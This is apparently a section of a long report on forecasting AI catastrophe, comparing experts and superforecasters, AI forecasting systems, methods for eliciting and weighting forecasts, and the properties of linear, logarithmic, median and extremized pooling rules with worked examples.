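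Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, and later raised the figure to about 75%. So the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress, and one of the most alarming scenarios overestimated it. Individual records are also unstable. Ajeya Cotra, an expert on AI risk, came third among the 421 forecasters, but in March she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her January forecasts for the year already looked much too conservative.

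These errors were part of a pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment from 2021 to 2023 in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. Someone who has underestimated AI progress several years in a row should raise their forecasts of it, but the repeated errors are not several independent reasons to change a forecast of catastrophe.

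### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to score above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

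Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast*, pointing out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, rather than in teams as they normally do, and rarely updated their forecasts. The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since one earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

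AI systems also do well in live competitions, which avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, including first. A year earlier, de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. By November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) described the best AI forecasters as equal to or better than top humans on traditional questions.

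It is unclear whether this skill extends to unusual questions. About a year earlier, FRI had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a market crash if one party wins an election. FRI is now testing these systems on a computer strategy game, where researchers can replay the same position many times and count how often each outcome occurs. AI progress also seems to be an exception. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

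Evidence on how well people forecast distant events is also limited. *Is it so much to ask*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a review by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, who found no good data on whether people who forecast well over short periods also do so over long ones.

Forecasts of rare events are hard to test for a different reason: it takes many questions. Suppose one forecaster gives 3% to every event in a set of independent rare events, and another gives 0.38%. If 3% is right, it takes about 80 questions on average for the results to favor the first forecaster by 20 to 1. If 0.38% is right, it takes about 160 to favor the second by the same ratio. An AI system could easily answer that many questions, and within a few years its record might show whether it forecasts rare events well. No comparable test is possible for forecasts about 2100. Good results on ordinary questions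 therefore give little reason to trust what the models behind AIRO forecast for 2100, including their higher forecasts of catastrophe than those of LEAP's experts.

### Paying people to predict each other

Ordinary rewards for accuracy don't work for questions about extinction, and may even bias the answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of an adviser who is asked whether a firm will go bankrupt and will be paid by that firm only after the quarter ends. A bankrupt firm won't pay, so the adviser does best by reporting zero risk. Forecasters who expect to be paid after 2100 have the same reason to report no risk of extinction before then.

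Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used, can pay forecasters immediately. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams and rewarding each person for being close to the other team's median. If both teams try to find the truth, each can best predict the other by working out the answer.

Karger and colleagues illustrate the incentives with three forecasters, who win a prize only if they all give the same number of deaths from pandemics over the next century. All three could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modeling. Each of these is stable, because nobody gains by changing their answer alone. Only 500 million remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of them will do the careful modeling, and everyone believes that careful modeling leads to the same number.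 They call this last belief a common prior, which the XPT's two groups very probably didn't have.

Karger and colleagues tested the method on short-run questions by paying some members of the public to match a panel of superforecasters and others for being right. The two groups did about equally well when the researchers scored the midpoint of each forecast, but the matching group did slightly worse when they scored the whole range.

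The panel consisted of 17 superforecasters who could themselves win prizes for accuracy, so the forecasts that participants were trying to predict were tied to reality. Lehmann notes that participants may simply have assumed the panel was close to the truth. When two teams predict each other's forecasts for 2100, those forecasts have no such tie, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would work in that case.

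The main criticism is that the method rewards conformity. Lehmann describes a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx" if they doubt the other player will recognize the species. Similarly, someone who believes the risk is 25% but expects the other team's median to be 0.38% scores best by reporting 0.38%.

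Karger and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest using large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding a particular fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But this works only for facts that outsiders can find. If each person's chance is 0.5%, as it might be for a researcher's practical knowledge, the whole team misses it 78% of the time.

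Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers to questions whose answers nobody can check, and concluded that the evidence for them is too weak to recommend using them yet. But in a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, rewarding people for being close to a combination of others' forecasts improved their estimates of low-probability events as much as rewarding them by Brier score did.

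### Weighting people by test questions

Another approach is to ask forecasters questions whose answers the organizers already know, and give more weight to those who do well. The best-known version is Roger Cooke's Classical Model.

1. For each test question, such as last year's output of some industry, each expert gives three numbers. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one and a 95% chance that it is below the highest.
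2. The three numbers mark out four ranges. Over many questions, a well-calibrated expert should find 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers in them.
3. If s₁ to s₄ are the actual shares over N questions and p₁ to p₄ the expected ones, the organizers calculate T = 2N × the sum of sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ). The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance.
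4. Multiplying this by a score for how narrow the expert's ranges are gives the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight.

The weights can differ greatly. With 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers in the four ranges. An expert with 2, 8, 8 and 2 gets a calibration score of 0.62, and one with 4, 6, 6 and 4 gets 0.006. If these two experts give equally narrow ranges, the first gets about 100 times the weight of the second.

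Cooke's method, which weights experts by their scores on test questions, beat equal weighting in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) notes that the comparison used the same questions and scoring formula that had set the weights. This favored Cooke's method, so the result doesn't show that the method improves answers to new questions.

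Having too few test questions is also a problem. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe's argument that ten questions are too few to tell whether experts are calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration takes 1,546 judgments.

Track records are even harder to judge when one surprise affects several questions, as happened with the XPT's four AI questions. Calleo showed that when the outcomes of test questions share a cause, the standard calibration score can make well-calibrated experts look badly calibrated. In simulations, a test meant to reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. In three real studies, 18 to 21 questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

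For AI catastrophe, the choice of test questions would largely determine how much weight each group gets. Questions on AI benchmarks would favor the experts, while a broad mix like the XPT's 38 would weight both groups about equally. No test question concerns anything like the end of civilization, so choosing the questions requires a judgment about which skills matter for forecasting catastrophe, and the two sides disagree about that.

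### Whether experts or superforecasters are more biased

Another way to choose between the groups is to consider how people came to belong to them. Clancy (2024), then a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, does this in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* for biological catastrophe, which also worried the XPT's experts far more than its superforecasters. Clancy gives a 3 in 4 chance that the superforecasters are right.

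The central argument is that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to study them and so become experts, but Clancy sees no reason why people who are too optimistic would do well in forecasting tournaments. Superforecasters also find out when they are wrong, whereas experts on catastrophe rarely do.

As evidence of general pessimism, Clancy compares the participants who were most and least worried about AI. The most worried third gave a 0.14% chance that a natural disaster, such as an asteroid or a supervolcano, will kill more than 10% of people by 2100, while the least worried third gave 0.01%. Fear of AI seems unlikely to explain this gap. However, the comparison divides people by worry rather than expertise. The XPT's median expert and median superforecaster gave nearly identical chances of natural extinction, so general pessimism among experts cannot easily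 explain the eightfold difference between the two medians on AI.

Clancy also notes that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower risks. Among superforecasters, the best fifth of predictors put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Clancy takes this as a sign that the best predictors understood their opponents better. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is close to the median will predict the median well even without understanding their opponents. Most participants gave low risks, so the test was easier for people who did the same.

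In a 2014 study, experts estimated how likely various groups were to carry out biological attacks between 2013 and 2022. The midpoints of their ranges add up to 2.75 attacks, and one occurred. Clancy reads this as mild evidence that the experts were too pessimistic. It is very mild, because even if 2.75 were the correct expectation, there would be one attack or none about a quarter of the time.

Critics reply that the superforecasters lack relevant knowledge. Clancy answers that their final forecasts came after months of discussion with experts, and that the skeptics of 2023 did even more reading without becoming more worried. But the results on the four AI questions show that discussion did not give the XPT's superforecasters the experts' sense of how fast AI was improving. Clancy wrote in May 2024, before the Olympiad result. Since then, superforecasters have had the corrective feedback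 on AI that the argument relies on, and most of it has shown that they underestimated how fast AI would improve.

The tournaments that identify superforecasters may also favor people who forecast very well in ordinary years but poorly when something unprecedented happens. Tournament questions usually resolve within about a year, and forecasts of little change tend to score well on them, which is why the no-change formula outscored individual XPT participants. Nobody has tested whether this selection effect exists, but it is as plausible as the claim that pessimists become experts.

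A reader who applied Clancy's odds to AI would start at three to one in favor of the superforecasters. If the four AI results together give a likelihood ratio of three in favor of the experts, and all of that evidence applies to forecasts of catastrophe, the odds return to even and the weighted average of the XPT's two extinction forecasts rises from 1.0% to 1.7%. If only some of it applies, the average falls between those two figures.

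## Combining the forecasts into one number

After weighting the two groups by their records, a reader still needs a pooling rule, a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. The simplest is a weighted average, but other respectable rules give very different answers.

### Three rules

The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean. If person i gives the event probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

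w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

The logarithmic pool is the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled so that all the outcomes add up to 100%. For a yes-or-no event it amounts to the weighted geometric mean of the odds, written oᵢ here:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ.

The median is the middle forecast when they are in order, or the midpoint of the two middle ones if their number is even.

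Suppose Ana gives a 20% chance of AI catastrophe and Ben gives 0.12%, matching the final medians of the concerned and skeptical groups of 2023. With equal weights, the linear pool is 10.06%, which is also the median because there are only two forecasts. For the logarithmic pool, Ana's odds are 0.25 and Ben's are about 0.0012. The square root of their product is 0.0173, which converts to a probability of 1.70%.

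The two pools differ because they use different midpoints. In percentage points, 10.06% is midway between the two forecasts. In ratios of odds, the midpoint is 1.70%, because Ana's odds are 14 times the pooled odds and the pooled odds are 14 times Ben's.

### When the rule matters more than the experts

When forecasts are this far apart, the formula can matter more than the choices people usually argue about, which are whom to include in a panel and how much to trust them. Matching the logarithmic pool's 1.70% with a linear pool would require cutting Ana's weight from 50% to 8%. Matching the linear pool's 10.06% with a logarithmic pool would require raising it to 85%. Track records don't justify shifts that large. Even if the XPT's four AI results raised the weight on the more worried side to 62%, the linear pool would rise only to 12.4% and the logarithmic pool to 3.2%.

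The rules also respond to different changes in the forecasts.

| Ana | Ben | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.12% | 10.06% | 1.70% |
| 40% | 0.12% | 20.06% | 2.75% |
| 20% | 0.012% | 10.01% | 0.54% |

The linear pool nearly doubles when Ana doubles her forecast, but it hardly moves when Ben divides his by ten, because his was already close to zero. However low Ben's forecast goes, the linear pool stays at 10% or more. The logarithmic pool has no such minimum, and it falls by about two-thirds when Ben divides his forecast by ten.

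The choice of rule makes little difference when forecasts are close together. Forecasts of 10% and 20% give a linear pool of 15% and a logarithmic pool of 14.3%. The XPT's two medians for extinction, 3% and 0.38%, are an intermediate case, with a linear pool of 1.69% and a logarithmic pool of 1.07%.

### The median of a split group

The median does not depend on how far the other forecasts are from the middle. In 2023, the most worried of the 11 skeptics ended at 2% and the least worried of the 11 concerned participants at 2.4%, so the median of all 22 was midway between them, at 2.2%. It would have been the same if the highest forecast had been 99% instead of 55%.

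Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it is unstable when a group has two camps and nobody in between. If 11 people say 20% and 10 say 0.12%, the median is 20%. If one person then switches from 20% to 0.12%, the median falls to 0.12%.

| Group | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 at 20%, 10 at 0.12% | 10.5% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 10 at 20%, 11 at 0.12% | 9.6% | 1.5% | 0.12% |

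The two pools barely change, but the median falls by a factor of 167. In such a group, the median depends on which camp has more members, and the organizers decide that by choosing whom to invite.

### Pooling before or after new evidence

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that some new evidence is five times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is not. They could each update and then pool their forecasts, or pool first and then update the result.

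| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 28.1% | 35.9% |
| Logarithmic pool | 8.0% | 8.0% |

Statisticians call a pooling rule externally Bayesian if updating on shared evidence before or after combining the forecasts gives the same result. The logarithmic pool has this property because it takes the geometric mean of the odds, which also rises fivefold when evidence multiplies everyone's odds by 5. *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* (Genest, 1984) showed that, under certain regularity conditions, the logarithmic pool is the only rule of its kind with this property. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators* (Genest, McConway and Schervish, 1986) later described every rule that has it, including versions of the logarithmic pool whose weights depend on the group's opinions, provided that shared evidence leaves the weights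 unchanged. The median also has the property for a yes-or-no event and an odd number of people, because multiplying everyone's odds by 5 leaves the same person in the middle.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, point out that a rule without this property is open to manipulation. If a government had promised to act once a panel's linear pool reached 30%, anyone who controlled the release of the new evidence could decide whether the government acted, because the result would be 28.1% if the evidence came out before the panel pooled its forecasts and 35.9% if it came out afterwards.

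But perhaps the order of pooling and updating should matter. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew 2025) imagines Daniel and Fang, two equally good judges of horses, forecasting whether a horse called Sugar will win today. Daniel thinks it very likely that Sugar also won yesterday, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. A newspaper then reports that she did. Daniel made the better forecast, so he arguably deserves more weight than before, but the logarithmic pool with fixed weights doesn't give him any more.

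A theorem that Howard Raiffa published in 1968 shows that updating a linear pool on new evidence gives the same result as updating each forecast separately and then averaging them with new weights. Each person's new weight is proportional to their old weight times the probability they gave to the evidence. Ana thought danger more likely, so she gave the evidence 1.8 times the probability that Ben did, and her weight rises from 50% to 64%. Averaging the updated forecasts of 55.6% and 0.6% with the new weights gives 35.9%. The figure of 28.1% comes from keeping the weights equal, which ignores what the evidence showed about Ana and Ben as forecasters.

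The logarithmic pool's guarantee also holds only for evidence whose strength everyone agrees on. If Ana gives an incident a likelihood ratio of 5 and Ben gives it a ratio of 1, the pooled odds rise by a factor of √5, or about 2.2, which matches neither person's view of the incident. Dietrich and List allow people to disagree about priors but assume they agree on what new information means, whereas forecasters of AI catastrophe disagree about both.

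### Merging outcomes

A second test concerns how finely the question divides the possible outcomes. Suppose Ana and Ben now both give AI catastrophe a 20% chance, but Ana expects that a catastrophe would end in extinction and Ben expects that some people would survive.

| | Extinction | Catastrophe with survivors | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18% | 2% | 80% |
| Ben | 2% | 18% | 80% |
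| Linear pool | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.5% | 6.5% | 87% |

If the organizers merge the first two columns before pooling, every rule gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, since Ana and Ben both said 20%. If they pool the three outcomes and merge afterwards, the linear pool still gives 20% but the logarithmic pool gives 13%. Elkin and Pettigrew show the same effect with weather. Two people both give a dry day a 50% chance but disagree about whether rain would be heavy or light, and the logarithmic pool gives a dry day about 52%.

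A pooling rule respects marginalization if merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them after. McConway proved in 1981 that, with three or more possible outcomes, only linear pools do this. This property protects a group from someone who controls the list of questions. In Dietrich and List's example, nobody can change a linear pool's probability of snow by adding hail to the agenda. A panel that uses the logarithmic pool has to choose its list of outcomes carefully, because asking about extinction separately can lower its forecast of catastrophe.

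Taking the median can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. If three experts divide their probabilities among three exclusive outcomes as 50-25-25, 25-50-25 and 25-25-50, the median for each outcome is 25%, so the medians add up to only 75%.

### Why no rule has every property

*Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveyed the many existing proposals for pooling forecasts and sorted them into a taxonomy. Much of the later work follows what Dietrich and List call the axiomatic method, in which researchers list the properties a good pooling rule should have and then look for a rule that has them all. When there are three or more possible outcomes, some short lists of reasonable properties rule out every acceptable rule.

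1. Suppose that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event, and that when everyone agrees on everything, the pool agrees with them. János Aczél and Carl Wagner, and independently McConway, proved that the rule must then be a linear pool, with the same weights for every event.
2. Albert Madansky had shown in 1964 that a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one person has all the weight. (It can pass by luck in particular cases, such as when everyone gave the evidence the same probability.)
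3. So any rule that has all these properties simply adopts one person's opinions and ignores everyone else's.

In another 1984 paper, Genest similarly showed that two appealing axioms of group rationality together produce a "consensus" that ignores all but one opinion.

These results do not apply to a single yes-or-no question. If a panel forecasts only whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, there are just two outcomes, so there is nothing to merge and the logarithmic pool meets every condition on the list. The conditions conflict when the same panel also forecasts smaller catastrophes or other causes, as the XPT's participants did.

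Requiring each forecaster's weight to be the same for every event is also a practical problem, because it would be natural to trust AI experts more about AI and nuclear experts more about nuclear war. Suppose an AI expert gives 20% to an AI catastrophe, 1% to a nuclear one and 79% to neither, while a nuclear expert gives 2%, 10% and 88%. If each expert gets 80% of the weight on the catastrophe in their own field and half the weight on "neither", the pooled probabilities are 16.4%, 8.2% and 83.5%, which add up to about 108%.

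Pooling can also create a correlation between events that every forecaster considers independent. Suppose Ana gives AI catastrophe and nuclear catastrophe a 20% chance each, Ben gives them 1% each, and both think the two are independent. The linear pool gives each catastrophe a 10.5% chance, so the chance of both would be 1.1% if they were independent. But the pool's chance of both is 2.0%, the average of Ana's 4% and Ben's 0.01%. Under the pool, one catastrophe makes the other more likely because it suggests that Ana's higher estimates were right. Elkin and Pettigrew consider this a serious defect, since a group that pools this way will accept a set of bets on which it is certain to lose money. Dietrich and List are less concerned. They note that logarithmic pools can have the same defect, and ask why a group should preserve accidental independence.

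### What one zero does

Seven XPT participants gave human extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. The logarithmic pool multiplies forecasts together, so any one of these zeros would have made the combined probability zero, however many people disagreed. If another participant had answered 100%, the rule would have given no answer, because both outcomes would have had a product of zero. Dietrich and List therefore define the logarithmic pool only for people who give every possible outcome a probability above zero.

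If nine people give 3% and a tenth gives zero, the linear pool is 2.7% and the median is 3%. The logarithmic pool is zero, and replacing the zero with a small number makes the result depend on which number is chosen.

| Replacement for the zero | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 0.001% | 1.4% |
| One in a million | 1.1% |
| One in a quadrillion | 0.14% |

Each zero matters less in a larger group, but the analyst's choice of replacement value, which the forecasters never see, can still have a large effect. With seven zeros among 88 people, replacing them with one in a million instead of 0.1% would cut the pooled odds by a factor of 1.7.

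The linear pool has the opposite weakness. One forecaster can't force it to zero but can stop it from getting close to zero. In a group of ten, one person who answers 100% guarantees a pooled forecast of at least 10%, even if the other nine have excellent reasons for thinking the event impossible.

### The dispute over averaging risk estimates

In 2021, members of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong argued about which mean to use to combine estimates of existential risk. One example used four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war: 1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%. Their arithmetic mean is 1.10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 0.84%.

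Supporters of the geometric mean of odds pointed to its record. In a 2014 study, Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled the forecasts of 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds beat both the arithmetic mean and the median. It also did best on 847 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.116, compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. Critics answered that the forecasters in such data were underconfident, so any method that produced more extreme forecasts would have looked good. The differences are also small, and they come from ordinary questions that were resolved soon, so neither data set shows how well these methods combine forecasts as far apart as 0.12% and 20%.

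Supporters also argued that the arithmetic mean throws information away. Suppose an outsider gives an event 10%, and an insider with privileged knowledge gives it either 0.1% or 0.01%. The arithmetic mean is about 5% in both cases. The geometric mean of odds is 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second, so it reflects how sure the insider is.

*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a November 2021 post that argues for the arithmetic mean, points out that the better-informed person may be the one with the higher forecast. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of the next 20 flips of a coin. The first gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million. The second gives one particular sequence 10%, an extraordinary claim that they would hardly make without a reason. Yet the geometric mean of odds gives that sequence only 0.03%. Whether Ben's 0.12% is like the first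 expert's forecast or the second's depends on which claim about AI is the extraordinary one, and the two sides in 2023 disagreed about that.

The post also describes a case where the arithmetic mean is the right choice. If one expert has the right model and the others add nothing, but nobody can tell which expert it is, the probability of the event is the average of the experts' probabilities. Supporters of the geometric mean accepted this for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, but not for experts who have already taken each other's arguments into account.

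Commenters on the post tested both means with awkward cases. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery with random numbers at one in 100 million and a tenth person says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which makes a cheap ticket look worth buying. In another case, ten people estimate the chance that someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine work from the length of the sequence and get one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and says one in ten. The estimates are the same as in the lottery case, but here the tenth person's is the most credible.

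Another commenter described a simulation in which experts watch the same process but stop watching at different times. Forecasts become more extreme as the outcome gets nearer, so the more extreme forecasts tend to come from the experts who know most, and averaging on the odds scale does better. This is a fair model of experts who differ only in how up to date they are, but it fits the 2023 groups poorly because they had largely the same evidence and disagreed about what it meant.

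The best mean also depends on what the reader wants the number for. Suppose a person must choose between a certain $10 and a ticket that pays $500 with an unknown probability, which two equally trusted experts put at 10% and 0.1%. If either expert may be right, the ticket is worth about $25 on average, which matches the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of odds values it at about $5, less than the certain $10. But if the same figures are the yearly chance that an institution fails, and the person wants to know how long it will last, the two estimates imply about 10 and 1,000 years, an average of 505. That corresponds to a yearly risk of 0.2%, far below both means.

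Scoring rules lead to a similar split. A reader who cannot tell whether Ana or Ben is the better forecaster could copy one of them at random. Under the Brier score, reporting the linear pool of 10.06% instead improves the reader's expected score by about 0.01 whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other forecast guarantees as much. Under the log score, the logarithmic pool of 1.70% guarantees the largest improvement. A reader who thinks the difference between 0.1% and 0.001% matters, rather than rounding both to zero, should prefer the log score and so has a reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

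Sometimes every kind of mean gives the wrong forecast. Suppose a dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to Ana, Ben and Carl, one card each, and the highest card wins. Ana and Ben each look at their own card and give Carl a 50% chance of winning, so any mean of their forecasts is also 50%. But either of them would have said 0% if they held the king, so Carl must have it, and his true chance is 100%.

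Dietrich and List describe a rule for such cases, in which people hold separate evidence. It multiplies the odds instead of averaging them. For two people who started from the same prior,

pooled odds = o₁ × o₂ / prior odds.

If two forecasters start at 50% and each finds independent evidence that lowers their forecast to 25%, the pooled forecast is 10%, lower than either. If both start at 10% and independent evidence raises each to 25%, the pooled forecast is 50%. The rule requires a shared prior, and the result depends heavily on it. Pooling Ana's 20% and Ben's 0.12% gives 2.9% with a prior of 1%, and 23% with a prior of 0.1%. The 2023 groups very probably had no common prior, and they had spent eight weeks sharing their evidence, so the formula does not fit them. Extremizing, which pushes a pooled forecast further from a baseline, is a rougher correction for unshared evidence.

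The forecasting group Samotsvety, whose members had strong records on public forecasting sites, used a compromise in 2022. Eleven members estimated the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming that no other catastrophe came before sufficiently advanced AI. Their estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and the lowest, took the geometric mean of the remaining odds and arrived at 25%. Trimming prevents a single forecast of zero from making the pooled forecast zero, but two zeros would still do so, which is why it would not have fixed a logarithmic pool of the XPT's answers.

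Trimming made little difference here, since including the two dropped forecasts would have given about 27%. The choice of forecasters mattered more. Five of the eleven had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined, and the same method applied to those five gave 14%.

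## Choosing a pooling rule when the disagreement persists

Ana's 20% and Ben's 0.12% give 10.06% under the linear pool and 1.70% under the logarithmic pool. Each rule suits a different kind of disagreement, so the choice between them depends on why the forecasters disagree.

### Private evidence and a common prior

Suppose Ana and Ben both start at 1%. Each then finds evidence that the other has not seen, and both arrive at 5%. Ana's odds have gone from 1:99 to 1:19, so her evidence has a likelihood ratio of 99/19, or about 5.2, and so does Ben's. A reader who wants to use all the evidence should start from the common prior and multiply by each ratio:

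pooled odds = 1/99 × 5.2 × 5.2 = 0.27, a probability of 21.5%.

This assumes that their evidence is independent, meaning that once we know whether the catastrophe happens, knowing what Ana found would not help us guess what Ben found. If they had both read the same report, we would multiply by the ratio of 5.2 only once, and the answer would stay at 5%.

We can't tell from the forecasts alone how to pool them. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random and tosses it, and two forecasters who see heads each give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. The combined forecast should be 2/3 if they saw the same toss, but 4/5 if they saw different tosses of that coin.

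When forecasters share only some of their evidence, the combined forecast falls between the results for fully shared and fully separate evidence. *Mixing Expert Opinion* (Weatherson 2021) works this out for two experts who inspect jars with some marbles in common. Starting from a prior of 50%, two forecasts of 70% combine to 70% if all the evidence is shared, 84% if none is, and about 77% if half is.

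Weatherson found that when one expert knows everything the other knows and more, the reader should roughly adopt the forecast further from the prior, since strong views usually come from more evidence. Even this rule requires an agreed prior, because on the odds scale Ana's 20% is further than Ben's 0.12% from a prior of 1%, but Ben's is further from a prior of 3%.

### Extremizing

Extremizing is a shortcut for the same correction. It pushes the pooled forecast away from a baseline:

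pooled odds = baseline odds × (logarithmic pool's odds / baseline odds)^d.

With d = 1, this is the ordinary logarithmic pool. If the baseline is the common prior and d is the number of forecasters, pooling is the same as multiplying all the likelihood ratios, so d = 2 turns the two forecasts of 5% into 21.5%. Values of d between 1 and the number of forecasters allow for partly shared evidence.

Jonathan Baron and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). First, random errors near the ends of the scale pull the mean toward 50%, though not the median, because someone who should say 2% can be too high by many points but too low by only two. Second, each forecaster moves toward 50% to allow for evidence they haven't seen, and no kind of average corrects for this.

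Extremizing has worked well on ordinary questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used a formula with one adjustable extremizing factor, and it beat several common methods on 69 geopolitical questions. But a forum post, *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, warns that the freedom to choose this factor is a reason for skepticism. For a catastrophe by 2100, there are no resolved questions to base that choice on.

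The baseline for extremizing matters even more than the factor. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, point out that many methods push forecasts away from 50% when they should push them away from the base rate. It rains in Phoenix on about 10% of days, so a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) also measure extremizing from the average outcome.

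For AI risk, the choice of baseline can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the pooled forecast. Extremizing the logarithmic pool of 1.70% with d = 2 gives 0.03% if the baseline is 50%, 2.9% if it is 1%, and 23% if it is 0.1%.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, studied how far to move the average forecast away from the prior when the reader knows the prior but not how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They scored each method by the share of the possible improvement over the prior that it guarantees. With two forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 50%, averaging guarantees 70.6%, and multiplying the average's distance from the prior by 1.292 guarantees 76%, the most any method can guarantee. For larger groups, the factor they recommend rises but never exceeds about 1.73.

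These corrections are small. In the example with a 1% prior and two forecasts of 5%, the factor of 1.292 gives 6.2%, far below the 21.5% that would follow if the forecasters' evidence were independent. A safe factor must be small because it also has to work when everyone has the same evidence, in which case any extremizing makes the forecast worse.

Their guarantee also assumes that each extra piece of evidence adds less the more the reader already has. That assumption fails if Ana and Ben each see a different one of two fair coin tosses and forecast whether the tosses differ. Each says 50%, although together they know the answer. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026) show in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* that, for two forecasters with independent evidence, a rule that combines log odds is never much worse than an ideal forecaster who knows everything. They also show that if the evidence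 can be related in any way, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%.

Satopää and colleagues report that the average forecast of a superforecaster team often needs little or no extremizing (moving it closer to 0 or 1), because the team's members have already shared most of what they know. The 2023 groups' averages should also need little extremizing, because the groups spent eight weeks exchanging arguments.

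### Different priors and the same evidence

Now suppose Ana and Ben have seen the same evidence and agree that its likelihood ratio is 5. Ana's forecast rose from 4.8% to 20%, and Ben's rose from 0.024% to 0.12%. The logarithmic pool of their current forecasts is 1.70%. They would get the same result by pooling their priors, which gives 0.35%, and then updating once on the evidence.

Extremizing with d = 2 from that pooled prior would give 8.0%. It would multiply the odds by 25 instead of 5, as though Ana and Ben had each found a separate piece of evidence. They share all their evidence, so extremizing is not justified here.

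If people have different priors and private evidence, Dietrich and List suggest pooling the priors geometrically and then multiplying by each person's private likelihood ratio. This counts everything once, but it needs each person's prior, which AI forecasters can't easily supply.

The linear pool has a different justification. Suppose the reader thinks that either Ana or Ben has the right picture of AI but doesn't know which. By the ordinary rules of probability,

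P(catastrophe) = P(Ana is right) × 20% + P(Ben is right) × 0.12%.

This is a linear pool weighted by the reader's confidence in each view. Ben's term adds almost nothing, so the pooled forecast is about 20% of the reader's confidence in Ana. It is 2.1% if that confidence is 10%, 5.1% if it is 25%, and 10.1% if it is 50%. A reader who thinks both may be wrong can add a third view with its own forecast.

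Dietrich and List think linear pooling is defensible as a fair way to represent a group's opinions but not as a way to track the truth. When people have the same information, they prefer logarithmic pooling, partly because it gives the same result whether people update before or after pooling. But linear pooling lacks this property only when its weights are fixed, and a reader who is unsure whose view is right should let the weights change with the evidence.

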